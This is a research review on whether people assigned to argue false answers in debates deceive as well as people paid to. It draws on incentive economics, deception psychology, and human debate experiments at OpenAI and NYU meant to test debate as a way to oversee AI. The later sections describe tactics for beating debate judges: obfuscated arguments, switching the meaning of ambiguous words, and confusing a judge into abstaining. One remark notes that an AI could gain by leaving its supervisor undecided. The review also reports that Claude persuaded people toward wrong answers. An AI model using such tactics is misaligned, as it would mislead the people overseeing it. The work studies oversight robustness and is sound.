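A simple model, which adds the motive supplied by a role to Smith and Walker's idea of decision cost, accounts for much of this. Suppose Ruth prepares for *e* hours. Let *P(e)* be her chance of winning after that much preparation and *c(e)* what the preparation costs her. Let *b* be the bonus for a win, and *m* the value in dollars that she puts on winning because of the role itself. She chooses *e* to maximise

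(*b* + *m*)*P(e)* − *c(e)*.

She keeps preparing until the burden of another minute would equal what it adds to her expected reward, which happens when (*b* + *m*)*P*′(*e*) = *c*′(*e*). In a purely instructed role *b* is zero, so the reward consists only of *m*.

Suppose, for example, that the researchers pay for her preparation time, so the only remaining drawback is boredom, which she would pay $3 an hour to avoid. Then *c(e)* = 3*e*. Suppose also that *P(e)* = 0.6*e*/(1 + *e*). She has no chance of winning without preparation, and she never wins more than 60% of the time however long she prepares, because some judges will see through any lie. Her best choice is then to prepare for √((*b* + *m*)/5) − 1 hours, or not at all if a win is worth $5 or less to her.

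| What a win is worth to Ruth (*b* + *m*) | Hours of preparation | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 0 | 0% |
| $20 | 1 | 30% |
| $45 | 2 | 40% |
| $80 | 3 | 45% |

Suppose Ruth is either a bored contractor, for whom winning is worth $5, or a competitive student debater, for whom it is worth $45. A $15 bonus raises the contractor's preparation from nothing to an hour, and her chance of winning from zero to 30%. The same bonus raises the student's preparation from two hours to about two and a half, and her chance of winning from 40% to just under 43%, a difference that would take thousands of debates to detect. Researchers who tested the bonus only on students like her would probably report that money makes no difference, which would be wrong for the contractor.

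Once Ruth is preparing at all, a small increase in the bonus raises her chance of winning, per dollar, by

*P*′(*e*)² / (*c*″(*e*) − (*b* + *m*)*P*″(*e*)).

The steepness of the curve, *P*′(*e*), appears squared because a steeper curve gives Ruth more reason to put in another hour and also makes that hour help more. Where the curve is nearly flat, as it was for the people repeating digits, payment changes almost nothing.

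In the model, *m* stays the same when the researchers introduce a bonus, and more motivation never makes Ruth worse at her task. Some experiments cast doubt on both assumptions.

### Bonuses that backfire

Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All*, argued that a very small payment can be worse than none. They gave 160 students at the University of Haifa 50 questions from a test similar to an IQ test. Everyone received 60 shekels (then about $17) for taking part. One group earned nothing more, and the others earned 0.1, 1 or 3 shekels for each correct answer. The students without a bonus averaged 28.4 correct answers. Those who earned 0.1 shekels (about 3 cents) per correct answer averaged 23.1, while those who earned 1 or 3 shekels averaged 34.7 and 34.1.

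Much of the drop came from students who had stopped trying. Eleven of the 40 students in the 3-cent group got fewer than 16 answers right, compared with six in the group without a bonus and none in the better-paid groups. Without these students, the no-bonus group averaged 33.1 correct answers and the 3-cent group 30.7, a smaller difference that was not statistically significant.

Gneezy and Rustichini found a similar pattern among teenagers who collected door to door for charity. Pairs offered no commission collected an average of 239 shekels, those offered 1% collected 154, and those offered 10% collected 219. Other people did not expect this. When 53 students could choose whether to give someone working on their behalf the 3-cent bonus or no bonus, 46 chose to pay it out of their own earnings. Oversight researchers who set a bonus by intuition could make the same mistake.

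Gneezy and Rustichini think that mentioning money changes how people see the situation. A student who would have taken the test seriously out of pride starts to weigh the effort against the bonus, and 3 cents isn't worth it. In the model, *m* falls when *b* appears. Suppose a win is worth $20 to Ruth when nobody mentions money, but a $3 bonus makes the debate feel like a badly paid job and reduces *m* to $5. Her preparation drops from an hour to about 16 minutes, and her chance of winning from 30% to 13%.

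The evidence for this effect is not very strong. In both experiments, the difference between no payment and the smallest payment was significant only at the 10% level. The blog Decision Science News quotes a reanalysis of the test scores in which the largest gap between two groups' medians was 13 answers, no more than the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles within the 1-shekel group. Differences between students therefore mattered at least as much as differences in pay.

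In a large experiment, DellaVigna and Pope (2018), *What Motivates Effort?*, compared 18 ways of motivating people to press two keys in turn and found that very low pay did not reduce effort. Psychological inducements without payment, such as promising to show people how they ranked, also raised effort, but less than payment did. DellaVigna and Pope had asked 208 experts to forecast the results, and a sizeable share wrongly expected low pay to reduce effort. But pressing keys is so dull that people may have had little motivation for the money to displace. Money could displace more motivation in a debate, as it could in collecting for charity, particularly among volunteers who signed up because they enjoy arguing.

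Very large bonuses carry the opposite risk, that people will perform worse under the pressure. Ariely, Gneezy and colleagues (2009) tested this in *Large Stakes and Big Mistakes*. They ran the experiment in rural India, where they could afford prizes that were large relative to local spending. Each of the 87 participants played six games that called for memory, dexterity or ingenuity, with a top prize of 4, 40 or 400 rupees a game. The largest prize was close to what an average person in rural India spent in a month. Players offered the small and medium prizes won 35.4% and 36.7% of the money they could have won, but those offered the largest won only 19.5%. In a puzzle that involved fitting nine metal pieces into a frame, about a quarter of the players offered the small prize reached the top level, and none of those offered the largest did.

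Ariely and colleagues then had 24 MIT students press two keys in turn and search grids of numbers for pairs that added up to 10, once for up to $30 a task and once for up to $300. For the higher pay, the students pressed the keys faster but found fewer pairs. In a third experiment, at the University of Chicago, the pay stayed the same, and participants solved an average of 1.16 out of three anagrams in private but 0.67 in front of the group. Psychologists have suggested that pressure makes people think consciously about skills that work better automatically, and that it narrows their attention when a problem calls for an unusual idea.

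In *Cognitive Biases: Mistakes or Missing Stakes?* (2023), Benjamin Enke and colleagues offered 1,236 university students in Nairobi similarly large bonuses, worth more than a month's income, and saw no such collapse. The students worked on reasoning problems that people tend to get wrong in predictable ways, for example by trusting a quick intuition. With the largest bonus, they spent about 40% longer on the problems, but their answers improved only slightly or not at all.

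High stakes don't always make people perform worse, and oversight researchers are unlikely to offer a month's income for a debate anyway. The Nairobi result is more useful as a warning that a researcher who timed debaters' preparation could easily conclude that a bonus had worked when their arguments were no better.

### Where arguing a false case falls

Even when people must search for a good strategy and have little motivation of their own to do so, a bonus helps only if they have the skill to benefit from extra effort. None of these experiments tested persuasion, so applying their results to Ruth takes some guesswork, which is easier if we split her job into parts.

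Ruth starts by searching sixty pages for passages that seem to support the wrong answer, a task similar to spotting typing errors, where payment often helps. She also has to invent a story that fits those passages and will hold up against the quotations her opponent is likely to produce. That is closer to problem solving, where reviewers found almost no benefit from payment. In two studies of puzzles that require people to abandon an obvious approach, paid participants took longer to find the answer. If the debate is live, she also has to argue under the kind of scrutiny that hurt people's performance on the anagrams. A bonus may therefore lead her to find more material, but unless she has had practice, it may not make her much better at using it.

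Her honest opponent, who only has to quote the rest of the sentence, may already be doing nearly as well as possible, like the people repeating digits. Paying both sides equally would then help the liar more, and judge accuracy would fall. But if the evidence against a lie is scattered across a long story, the honest debater also has to search hard for it, and an equal bonus could help the honest side at least as much.

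Camerer and Hogarth warn against applying results from volunteers, who probably have unusually strong motives of their own, to people who take part for other reasons. A bonus can also change who signs up. In the laboratory experiments described in *Sorting and Incentive Effects of Pay-for-Performance*, more productive participants tended to choose performance pay over a fixed salary. Participants also produced more on average under performance pay, whichever scheme they preferred. If researchers advertise $6 for every judge a debater deceives, they may attract people who expect to be good at deceiving judges. This is useful if they want the strongest liars they can find, but to measure the effect of the bonus itself, they have to recruit everyone on the same terms and then randomly choose who gets it.

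## Whether people deceive as well on instruction as for gain

Unlike spotting typing errors or solving anagrams, Ruth's job requires her to make someone believe something false, which many people dislike doing. An experimenter's request removes most of the guilt, because the researchers have approved the lie, and most of the fear, because nobody will punish her or think less of her if the judge sees through it. But it also removes the gain, since an unpaid debater makes nothing by hiding half a sentence, while someone who hides a fault in a used car may make several hundred dollars.

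A sanctioned lie is one the speaker tells because the experimenter asked for it, not by choice. For it to stand in for a lie told for gain, a debater must be willing to mislead the judge, work at it, and have the skill to find a false argument the judge will accept. Having one of these doesn't guarantee the others. A debater may be happy to defend the wrong answer but spend only five minutes on it, or may spend a whole evening and find no argument that works.

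### Reluctance to lie when lying pays

*Deception* (Gneezy, 2005) measured people's reluctance to lie with a two-player game. Only the first player knew what each of two options would pay. That player told the second, truthfully or not, which option would earn the second player more. The second player then chose an option for both of them. In one version, a successful lie moved $1 from the second player to the first. In another, the liar gained $1 and the other player lost $10, and in a third, a successful lie moved $10 from the second player to the first.

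Some first players may have told the truth only because they thought the honest option was fairer. To check, Gneezy had other participants choose between the same payments directly, without sending a message.

| Gain to the liar | Loss to the other player | Share who lied | Share who took the money when no lie was needed | First share divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | 36% | 66% | 55% |
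| $1 | $10 | 17% | 42% | 40% |
| $10 | $10 | 52% | 90% | 58% |

Only about half of the people who wanted the money seem to have been ready to lie for it, since the two shares would have matched if all of them had been. Gneezy concluded that people weigh their own gain and the other person's loss when they decide whether to lie. Hurkens and Kartik (2009), in *Would I Lie to You?*, offered the simpler explanation that perhaps some people never lie and the rest lie whenever they prefer the outcome of lying. The ratios in the last column are consistent with this, because they are close enough that chance could account for the differences. If this explanation is right, a larger bonus would not make an honest person lie.

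Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019), in *Preferences for Truth-Telling*, combined 90 experiments with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. In a typical experiment, you roll a die in private, report the number and earn more for a higher one. Nobody can tell whether you lied, but the researchers can compare everyone's reports with what fair dice would produce. On average, people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. At $1 a point, people would average $3.50 if everyone were honest and $6 if everyone reported a six, so the actual average would be about $4.13. Raising the stakes from a few cents to $50 made little difference. Abeler and colleagues concluded that people want both to be honest and to be seen as honest.

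An assigned role should keep Ruth's wish to appear honest from holding her back. The judge knows that the researchers chose which debater has to defend a false answer, so he can't infer anything about her character from her argument. Her wish to be honest probably holds her back much less too, since most people don't think of an actor as a liar. Permission may therefore do more than money to make people willing to argue a false case. Any remaining reluctance is likely to be about particular tricks, such as cutting a sentence in half.

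Paying judges more for correct verdicts could bring back some of the guilt, because Ruth's success would then cost the judge money. First players in Gneezy's game lied less often when the other player had more to lose.

### Lies told on request

The National Research Council's *In the Mind's Eye* (1991), a review of research on human performance, noted that critics could object to laboratory studies of lying because the liars have no experience of deception, and because lying at an experimenter's request may differ in kind from lying in ordinary social life.

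Feeley and deTurck (1998), in *The behavioral correlates of sanctioned and unsanctioned deceptive communication*, compared lies that an experimenter requested with lies that people chose to tell. They gave 93 students a set of anagrams, and an accomplice of the researchers drew some of the students into looking at the answers. The experimenter asked some of these cheats to hide what they had done and left the others to decide what to say. An interviewer then asked the students how they had solved the anagrams. In the videotaped interviews, the students who lied without instructions made fewer speech errors and hesitated less than those who lied on request. They also looked at the interviewer less and referred less often to other people.

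It is hard to say whether people lied better on instruction or for gain. Fluent speech probably makes a liar more believable, but people around the world treat an averted gaze as the main sign of lying. They are apparently wrong, since the meta-analysis *Moderators of nonverbal indicators of deception* (Sporer and Schwandt, 2007) found no evidence that liars avoid eye contact. It did find that many links between lying and nonverbal behaviour depended on whether someone had sanctioned the lie and on how motivated and prepared the liar was.

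Another comparison, *Exploring sanctioned and unsanctioned lies in interpersonal deception*, found that the two groups of liars didn't differ in how nervous or involved they felt, and the interviewers noticed no difference in how they behaved. It concluded that sanctioned lies are suitable for research. But the speakers who told the truth didn't stand out from the liars either, so the study was unlikely to detect a subtler difference between two kinds of lie.

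Most of these cues are useless to the judge of a written debate, who can't see where Ruth is looking or read the words she deleted. Hartwig and Bond's *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues* (2014) is more relevant to such a judge, because nearly half of the cues in the studies they combined concerned what people said. They measured how well a statistical formula could separate lies from truths using several cues at once, on a scale where 0 means the cues didn't help and 1 means they identified every lie.

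Across 144 groups of speakers, the average was 0.52. It was 0.54 when the liars had no motive beyond the experimenter's instruction, 0.48 when they had a moderate one and 0.55 when they had a strong one. Most of the strongly motivated liars were covering up a crime, typically in a real investigation, yet their lies were about as easy for a formula to detect as those of volunteers who merely followed instructions. Hartwig and Bond suggest this may be because innocent suspects are just as desperate for the police to believe them as guilty ones, so high stakes affect liars and truth-tellers alike.

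This offers some reassurance to researchers who rely on instructed roles, but less than it may seem. Only 16 of the groups had strong motives, and their lies were both important and unsanctioned, so the effects of these two features could have cancelled out. The results also concern signs of lying in the liars' own statements. Ruth's judge already knows that one of the two debaters is defending a false answer, and Ruth is more likely to lose because her opponent finds the rest of the sentence than because her writing shows that she is lying.

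Payment can also reveal who is lying. Bond, Howard and colleagues (2013), in *Overlooking the Obvious*, created an incentive that predicted when people would lie, and judges who knew about it could tell lies from truths almost perfectly. If researchers pay a bonus only to the dishonest debater, they must keep the judge from finding out who is eligible for it. Offering both debaters the same bonus avoids the problem.

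### Whether wanting to succeed gives a liar away

The psychologist Bella DePaulo and colleagues proposed that a strong wish to deceive can make people worse at it, which became known as the motivational impairment effect. In *Detecting the Deceit of the Motivated Liar* (1983), DePaulo, Lanier and Davis predicted that the effect would depend on what the judge could see or hear, because a motivated liar can choose words carefully but has less control over face and voice, where the extra tension shows. They found that judges who could see or hear the speakers caught motivated liars more easily than unmotivated ones, while judges who had only a typed transcript caught them less easily.

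Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined research in which 24,483 people tried to tell lies from truths. These judges were right 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. In the 20 studies that varied the speakers' motivation, motivated speakers' lies were slightly easier to catch, by 0.17 standard deviations. In comparisons between studies, judges were about equally accurate whether speakers had no special motivation (53.4% right) or some (53.9%).

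Motivation had a clearer effect on whether people looked honest. Judges who saw silent video believed unmotivated speakers 54% of the time and motivated ones 47%. Motivation made no difference when judges could only hear the speakers. Bond and DePaulo think that people who fear being disbelieved start to resemble the popular image of a tormented liar, even when they are telling the truth. In a later experiment, Burgoon, Hamel and colleagues found that motivated interviewees moved more and stumbled more over their words whether or not they were lying (*Factors that facilitate or impair kinesic and vocalic nonverbal behaviors*).

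In *Testing for the Motivation Impairment Effect during Deceptive and Truthful Interaction*, Burgoon and Floyd (2000) rejected the idea that motivation generally hurts a liar's nonverbal performance. They argued that liars plan their behaviour and adjust it when a listener seems suspicious. They also criticised earlier experiments for rarely checking that the supposedly motivated people cared more about succeeding, and for inferring poor performance from the judges' accuracy instead of measuring the performance itself.

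In their own experiment, Burgoon and Floyd had students discuss personal topics in pairs, with one student in each pair lying about some of them. They compared several kinds of motivation with ratings of how the speaker came across. More motivation mostly went with a better performance or made no difference, whether the speaker was lying or telling the truth. The exception was people preoccupied with controlling their nerves, who seemed less pleasant. This is fairly weak evidence against DePaulo's theory, because they calculated about 200 correlations, and around ten would have been statistically significant by chance.

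The dispute is mostly about faces and voices, so it has little bearing on written debate. The two sides largely agree about words. DePaulo's theory predicts that motivated liars will be harder to catch when judges can only read what they say, and Burgoon and Floyd also expected motivation to help liars. If they are right, someone who lies only because they were told to should do worse in a written debate than someone with something at stake.

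### A test in text chat

Woodworth, Hancock and Goorha, in *The Motivational Enhancement Effect*, tested this in live conversation. They put 148 students into pairs of strangers. Half the pairs talked face to face and the other half by text chat. Each pair discussed four topics, such as a recent mistake and the most unpleasant job they had ever had to do. One student in each pair had to lie about two of the topics, and the other didn't know this until the conversation was over.

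Woodworth and colleagues gave some of the liars only an instruction to lie. They told the others that research had shown that good liars do better in their jobs and friendships. This claim was untrue, but the students who heard it rated the importance of deceiving their partner at 5.2 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.2 for those who had only the instruction.

In text chat, the motivated students deceived their partners more successfully. Partners rated the other students as less truthful when they were lying than when they weren't, but rated the motivated students about the same either way. Face to face, motivation had no reliable effect on how accurately partners judged the speaker's truthfulness. Woodworth and colleagues point out that a liar who is typing doesn't have to control a nervous expression and has time to compose and revise a message. A liar who doesn't care about succeeding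 may not use that time.

Hancock, Curry and colleagues analysed 242 of the transcripts and found that unmotivated liars used more negations when they lied, while motivated liars avoided causal terms such as "because". Woodworth and colleagues take the negations as a sign of cruder lying. They also report that partners asked motivated liars fewer questions. An invented reason gives the other person something to ask about, so it can be safer to leave reasons out. A dishonest debater usually can't do this, because a judge expects reasons.

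This experiment comes closer to written debate than anything else in the deception research, but it has several weaknesses. Each combination of medium and motivation had only 17 or 18 pairs. The main measure was the gap between how truthful the liars said they had been and how truthful their partners thought they were. Motivated students also said they had been less truthful overall, so bolder lies could have widened the gap without being more convincing, although the partners' own ratings suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. Unlike Ruth's judge, who expects a lie and hears from both sides, the partners were unsuspecting and had no opponent to tell them that a story was false.

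The experiment is still a problem for anyone who relies on instruction alone, because even a small increase in how much the liars cared seems to have made them more successful. The experimenters motivated them with a story about why lying matters, without paying them, which fits Read's argument that experimenters can often get the effects of payment in other ways.

### Fake personalities

Research on personality tests seems to point the opposite way. Employers use these tests to choose between applicants, who therefore have a reason to make themselves look good. Researchers ask volunteers to fake their answers to see how far people can distort them. Viswesvaran and Ones (1999) combined such studies in *Meta-analyses of fakability estimates*. Birkeland, Manson and colleagues (2006), in *A Meta-analytic Investigation of Applicant Faking on Personality Measures*, combined 33 studies that compared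 real applicants with people who weren't applying for anything. The table gives the average rise in scores, in standard deviations. The figures for instructed volunteers come from studies in which the same people answered both honestly and dishonestly.

| Trait | Volunteers told to fake | Real applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional stability | 0.93 | 0.44 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Openness | 0.76 | 0.13 |
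| Extraversion | 0.54 | 0.11 |

An instruction to fake would raise a typical person's conscientiousness score from the 50th percentile to about the 81st, while a real job application would raise it to about the 67th. People who had nothing to gain therefore distorted their answers on this trait roughly twice as much as people who wanted a job, and the difference was far larger on openness.

One reason is that everyone in the first group was told to fake, while only some applicants choose to. If half of all applicants faked as thoroughly as the volunteers and the other half answered honestly, the average rise for conscientiousness would be 0.445, almost exactly what Birkeland and colleagues found. But many applicants may instead each exaggerate a little. *Applicant Faking on Personality Tests* (Tett and Simonet, 2021) describes some applicants who say the opposite of what they believe about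 themselves, some who polish the truth, and others who give whatever answer they think the employer wants without considering whether it is true of them.

Applicants and non-applicants may also differ in their real personalities. Hu and Connelly (2021), in *Faking by actual applicants on personality tests*, avoided this problem by combining 20 studies in which the same people took a test both as applicants and when little depended on it. People scored moderately higher as applicants. The difference was larger when the application came first, which makes it harder to give a single figure for how much real applicants fake.

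Real applicants are also more selective about which traits they exaggerate. Birkeland and colleagues found that the pattern of inflated traits changed for some jobs, such as sales, which suggests that people concentrate on the traits they think the job requires. A volunteer told to look as good as possible has less reason to hold back on any trait, so real applicants may tell fewer but better-chosen lies.

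Stronger motives don't necessarily produce more faking. Tett and Simonet describe a study in which Hogan and colleagues gave rejected applicants the same test again after six months. The applicants knew their first attempt had failed, but their scores hardly rose. Hogan and colleagues took this to mean that people always present the self they want others to see.

These results are good evidence that an instruction can make people willing to deceive, but weak evidence about effort and skill, because faking a questionnaire takes little of either. It is easy to tell that an employer would prefer "I always finish my work on time" to its opposite, and much harder to find a misleading passage in a sixty-page report.

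### Fake illnesses

Feigning an illness takes more skill. People who want compensation for a head injury may have to describe believable symptoms, keep their story consistent and fail memory tests by a plausible amount. Psychologists who develop tests for malingering (feigning illness for gain) often use a simulation design, in which they ask healthy volunteers to pretend to be ill and compare their answers with those of real patients.

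Richard Rogers, who edited the handbook *Clinical Assessment of Malingering and Deception*, has long criticised how researchers use this design. He pointed out the paradox of studying people who fake because they were asked to, in order to learn about people who fake when a doctor asks them to be honest. A real malingerer may be trying to avoid prison or win a large settlement, and may have to keep up the act for months. A student volunteer has to keep it up for only an hour, gets a small reward at most, and has no reason to worry about failing.

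The alternative is to study real patients whom experts have identified as malingerers. These people have the right motives, but the experts may have misclassified some of them, and the most skilful malingerers are missing from the sample because nobody has caught them. Simulation designs avoid this problem because the researchers know who is faking. Rogers therefore recommended using both approaches and making simulations more demanding. Researchers would give volunteers a realistic situation, time to prepare and a reason to succeed, and ask them afterwards whether they understood the instructions and how hard they tried.

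Debate researchers also need to know which side is wrong, so Ruth is in the same position as Rogers's volunteer. If she loses, asking her how hard she tried would help a little to explain why, although people don't always know how much harder they could have worked. Asking whether she noticed a misleading argument and decided not to use it would be more useful, because it would distinguish reluctance to mislead from failure to find a misleading argument.

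### Paying people to mislead

In *Nothing but the Truth?* (2008), Cheryl Boudreau and Mathew McCubbins studied how people learn from experts they have reason to distrust. Participants acted as jurors and earned money by solving mathematics problems with two possible answers. Two experts who knew the correct answer advised them. One expert earned money when the jurors were right, and the other earned money when they were wrong and so had a financial reason to mislead them.

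The jurors did better with the experts' advice than they would have done alone, because the experts told the truth more often than theory predicted. In theory, the expert who profits from mistakes should always recommend the wrong answer, so the two experts should always disagree, and jurors who can't tell which expert is which should ignore them both. Penalties for lying, or a threat that someone would check the experts' statements, made the experts more truthful and improved the jurors' decisions further. Letting the experts exchange reasons also helped.

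The experiment seems encouraging for debate, but part of its success depended on experts being free to give the right answer if they felt uncomfortable about misleading the jurors. Ruth has to defend her assigned answer, so any reluctance can only show up in how well she argues, for example in a quotation she leaves out. That is harder for researchers to notice than a truthful answer from someone who earns money when jurors are wrong. Such a truthful answer also shows that, as Abeler and colleagues' results would lead us to expect, a real payoff doesn't guarantee that someone will try hard to deceive.

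In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people take an online quiz while chatting by text with a persuader, who tried to steer them towards a correct answer on some questions and an incorrect one on others. The persuader was either another person, who could earn a bonus for being persuasive, or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2024. The quiz takers could also earn a bonus for accuracy.

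When the persuaders argued for correct answers, quiz takers chose the suggested answer 85% of the time with a human persuader and 89% of the time with Claude. When they argued for incorrect answers, the figures were 35% and 46%. Claude's advantage was about three times as large for false answers as for true ones. This may be partly because many quiz takers would have chosen the true answer anyway, which left less room for improvement. But it suggests that paid people were some way short of the best possible performance at arguing for false answers.

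The experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues doesn't show whether the paid human persuaders lacked willingness, effort or skill. A model can produce a fluent, detailed case for a wrong answer in seconds, while a person has to think of one during the conversation. Some people may also have felt bad about costing a stranger the bonus. The experiment had no unpaid persuaders, so it doesn't show how much the money helped.

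No one argued for the other side, either. Like a dishonest consultant, the persuader only had to make an argument that sounded right to someone who might not know the answer. In a debate, the argument also has to hold up against an opponent who has read the source and wants to discredit it.

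## What debaters stood to gain in the debate experiments

Between 2019 and 2023, researchers at OpenAI and New York University (NYU) had people debate questions whose answers the researchers already knew. Some debaters earned a bonus for each judge they persuaded, and others competed for a place on a leaderboard. At OpenAI, some debaters were the researchers themselves, who wanted to know whether a debater could win by lying.

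### OpenAI's search for a winning lie

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates they held with a few contractors in the second half of 2019. The researchers settled on tricky physics problems, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts. One debater argued honestly for the right answer, while the other defended a clearly worse one. The researchers wanted judges to identify the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. Once the rules met this target, they planned to test them with harder questions, outside opponents and perhaps a bounty. They didn't need a bounty in 2019 because they could still easily find failures themselves.

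At first the debaters wrote whatever they liked, in short turns. The dishonest debater could ignore an awkward question, pretend not to understand it or change the subject. Even clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate were unreliable. The researchers then made each round focus on a single disputed claim from the round before. This made evasion harder, but dishonest debaters could exploit ambiguous words instead.

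One debate was about an iceberg with an air bubble inside it, floating in a tub. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water, but the tub won't necessarily overflow, because the air no longer displaces any. If it means the ice and the air together, the displacement doesn't increase. The dishonest debater could switch to whichever meaning helped defend the step under attack, and the honest debater had only 250 characters to explain the switch. The researchers introduced cross-examination to prevent such switches.

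Barnes and colleagues describe no reward for winning these debates. But they were looking for weaknesses in the rules, so a lie that won was useful to them, and they had a professional reason to look for one. A hired stranger would not have had that reason. In at least one debate, Beth Barnes argued both sides alone.

In August 2020 the group started looking for outside opponents. In *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*, Barnes offered $30 an hour to people willing to train as honest debaters, ideally for at least five hours a week over two months or more. The dishonest role was unpaid. For that role, Barnes wanted people who understood the physics, were "very good at argumentation and deception" and believed that some dishonest strategy ought to win. If they failed to break the protocol, the group would probably make the test harder, perhaps by recruiting more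 people or offering prizes for dishonest wins. Barnes also asked to hear from anyone who would take part only for pay or prizes.

An economist would object that neither side had a salient reward. The recruitment criteria partly made up for this, because someone who already thinks debate is broken would probably enjoy proving it for at least an evening or two. It is less clear that a volunteer would spend two months practising, as the honest debaters were supposed to.

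### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

By the end of 2020 the group had found a more serious problem, the obfuscated argument, which Barnes and Christiano describe in *Debate update*. This is a long argument for a false conclusion. It contains only a few mistakes, and neither debater knows where they are. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong but can't show the judge a faulty step.

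In the prime-counting example, Bob always knew which half of Alice's count was wrong, so he could expose her in about twenty halvings. With an obfuscated argument, the honest debater doesn't know which part is wrong. Suppose the question is whether a number hundreds of digits long has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater can use a standard test to show that it does. The dishonest debater replies that it has none below some value *X* and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but to find out which, the honest debater would have to find a factor, and that could take too long to be practical.

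Barnes and Christiano give a general recipe in terms of logic. Suppose a dishonest debater wants to defend a false claim *F*. She picks a statement *A* that, as far as either debater can tell, has a 50% chance of being true, and argues that

1. *A* is true, and
2. if *A* is true, then *F* is true.

Because *F* is false, exactly one of these steps is false. It is the second if *A* is true and the first if *A* is false. She then defends each step in the same way with a new 50-50 statement. After *d* rounds the argument has 2^*d* steps, of which exactly one is false. After ten rounds, one step in 1,024 is false, so an opponent who can only guess where to attack has about a 0.1% chance of picking it.

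The judge can't solve this by distrusting long arguments, because some true conclusions also need long arguments. A dishonest debater can attack a valid long argument by insisting that it must contain a mistake somewhere, which is what an honest debater says about an obfuscated argument. Barnes and Christiano thought a judge might learn to recognise the trick in the example about factors, where one side's argument is short and the other's requires an enormous search. They saw no such clue in physics, and believed they could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics problem they had been using.

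Their evidence was a set of examples. When a reader asked whether they had tested if other experts could find the flaws in the arguments, Barnes replied that they hadn't done so systematically. In a 2021 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Barnes said that the group had reviewed the arguments and found them convincing, but had not "robustly experimentally shown" that the strategy works. Barnes expected that people could become good at using it with practice.

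The lack of a bonus does little to weaken these findings, because a lie that works reveals a weakness in the protocol no matter what the liar earned. If OpenAI's researchers had instead reported that honesty always won, readers would have needed to know much more about how motivated the dishonest debaters were.

### Freelancers who earned a bonus for each judge

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, paid writers for persuading judges. They received 112 applications through the freelancing site Upwork, tested 24 of the applicants and hired the best 14. The questions came from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts, most of them science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. For each question, a writer defended one of two answers in up to 500 characters and chose one to three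 quotations to support it. Another writer's argument for the other answer appeared beside it, but neither writer replied to the other.

Writers earned $18 per story, plus a bonus for each judge who chose an answer they had defended: 10 cents if the answer was right and 50 cents if it was wrong. Parrish and colleagues set the higher rate because it is harder to argue convincingly for a wrong answer. They didn't tell the writers which answers were right until the judges had finished. Someone who had read the story could often tell, but nobody formally assigned the writers to lie.

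Writers earned an average bonus of $7.43 per story, and about two-thirds of it probably came from judges who chose a wrong answer. A writer defended about seven right answers and seven wrong ones per story, and five judges assessed each. If the judges chose the right answer 72% of the time, she would earn about $2.56 for defending right answers and $4.97 for defending wrong ones. The total, $7.53, is close to the actual average.

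This payoff was real and salient, since writers could see how many judges had chosen each of their answers. It is less clear that it was dominant. Parrish and colleagues estimated that a story took about an hour and that writers earned $21.04 an hour after fees, or 35 cents a minute. Judges in the main experiment chose an answer 4.2 percentage points more often for each additional quotation that supported it. If the same was true of the five judges who determined the bonus, an extra quotation for a wrong answer was worth about 10 cents to the writer, which she could earn in 18 seconds. An extra quotation for a right answer was worth 2 cents, or less than four seconds' earnings. A writer who cared only about money would usually have done better to start another story, if there was one, than to improve an argument she had already written.

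In the main experiment, 194 people recruited online served as judges. They had 90 seconds per question and could look through the whole story. On about half of the questions, for example, judges who saw only the story chose the right answer 68.0% of the time, compared with 73.3% for those who also saw the writers' quotations and 71.7% for those who saw both the quotations and the arguments. The quotations improved accuracy, but adding the arguments did not improve it further. In a follow-up survey of 91 judges, 21 said they ignored the arguments, some after finding them too misleading.

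### A second turn and a larger bonus

In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested whether the earlier arguments had failed to help because nobody had answered them. They hired new writers to attack those arguments. The paper gives the number of writers as ten in one place and twelve in another. The fee was again $18 per story. The bonus for each judge who chose the answer a writer had argued for rose to 20 cents if that answer was right and 75 cents if it was wrong. The average bonus was about $7.20, almost the same as before, partly because only three judges assessed each question instead of five.

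Writers also earned the 75 cents when a judge declined to answer. A liar could therefore earn the full amount by confusing the judge, without making the wrong answer believable. This may be a sensible way to reward a liar, because an AI system that can't persuade its supervisor of something false might still benefit from leaving the supervisor unable to decide.

The judges this time were the 16 most accurate of 32 freelancers, and they had up to five minutes for each judgment. When they had little reason to abstain, they were right 74.8% of the time with only the story and quotations, 72.8% with the first arguments added, and 72.2% with the counter-arguments as well. None of these differences was statistically significant. The arguments still had no reliable effect when the researchers made abstaining more attractive.

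Unusually for this field, Parrish and colleagues also checked how hard the writers seemed to have tried. They read four of the stories and rated each argument from 1 to 10, according to whether they could think of a better one. First-round arguments averaged 7.5 for right answers and 7.2 for wrong ones, and counter-arguments averaged 7.9 and 7.1. Writers defending wrong answers appear to have worked nearly as hard as their opponents, though the gap was wider in the second round. Parrish and colleagues point out that there are many more ways to mislead than to be accurate, so a rater can more easily imagine a different false argument and mark down the one on the page. The ratings also can't account for false arguments that the raters didn't think of.

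### Competitive debaters on a leaderboard

Michael and colleagues used the same collection of stories but changed almost everything else. Their 19 participants, all NYU employees, took turns as debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debating team, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal argument for six years. Julian Michael said in a later talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, that they had hired half of the debating team.

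The researchers asked everyone to maximise their average score in each role and ranked them on leaderboards by that score, but described no payment that depended on a debater's score. The same people filled all the roles, so debaters probably earned the same flat hourly wage as judges. If so, a dishonest debater who won could gain pride and a higher rank but no extra money.

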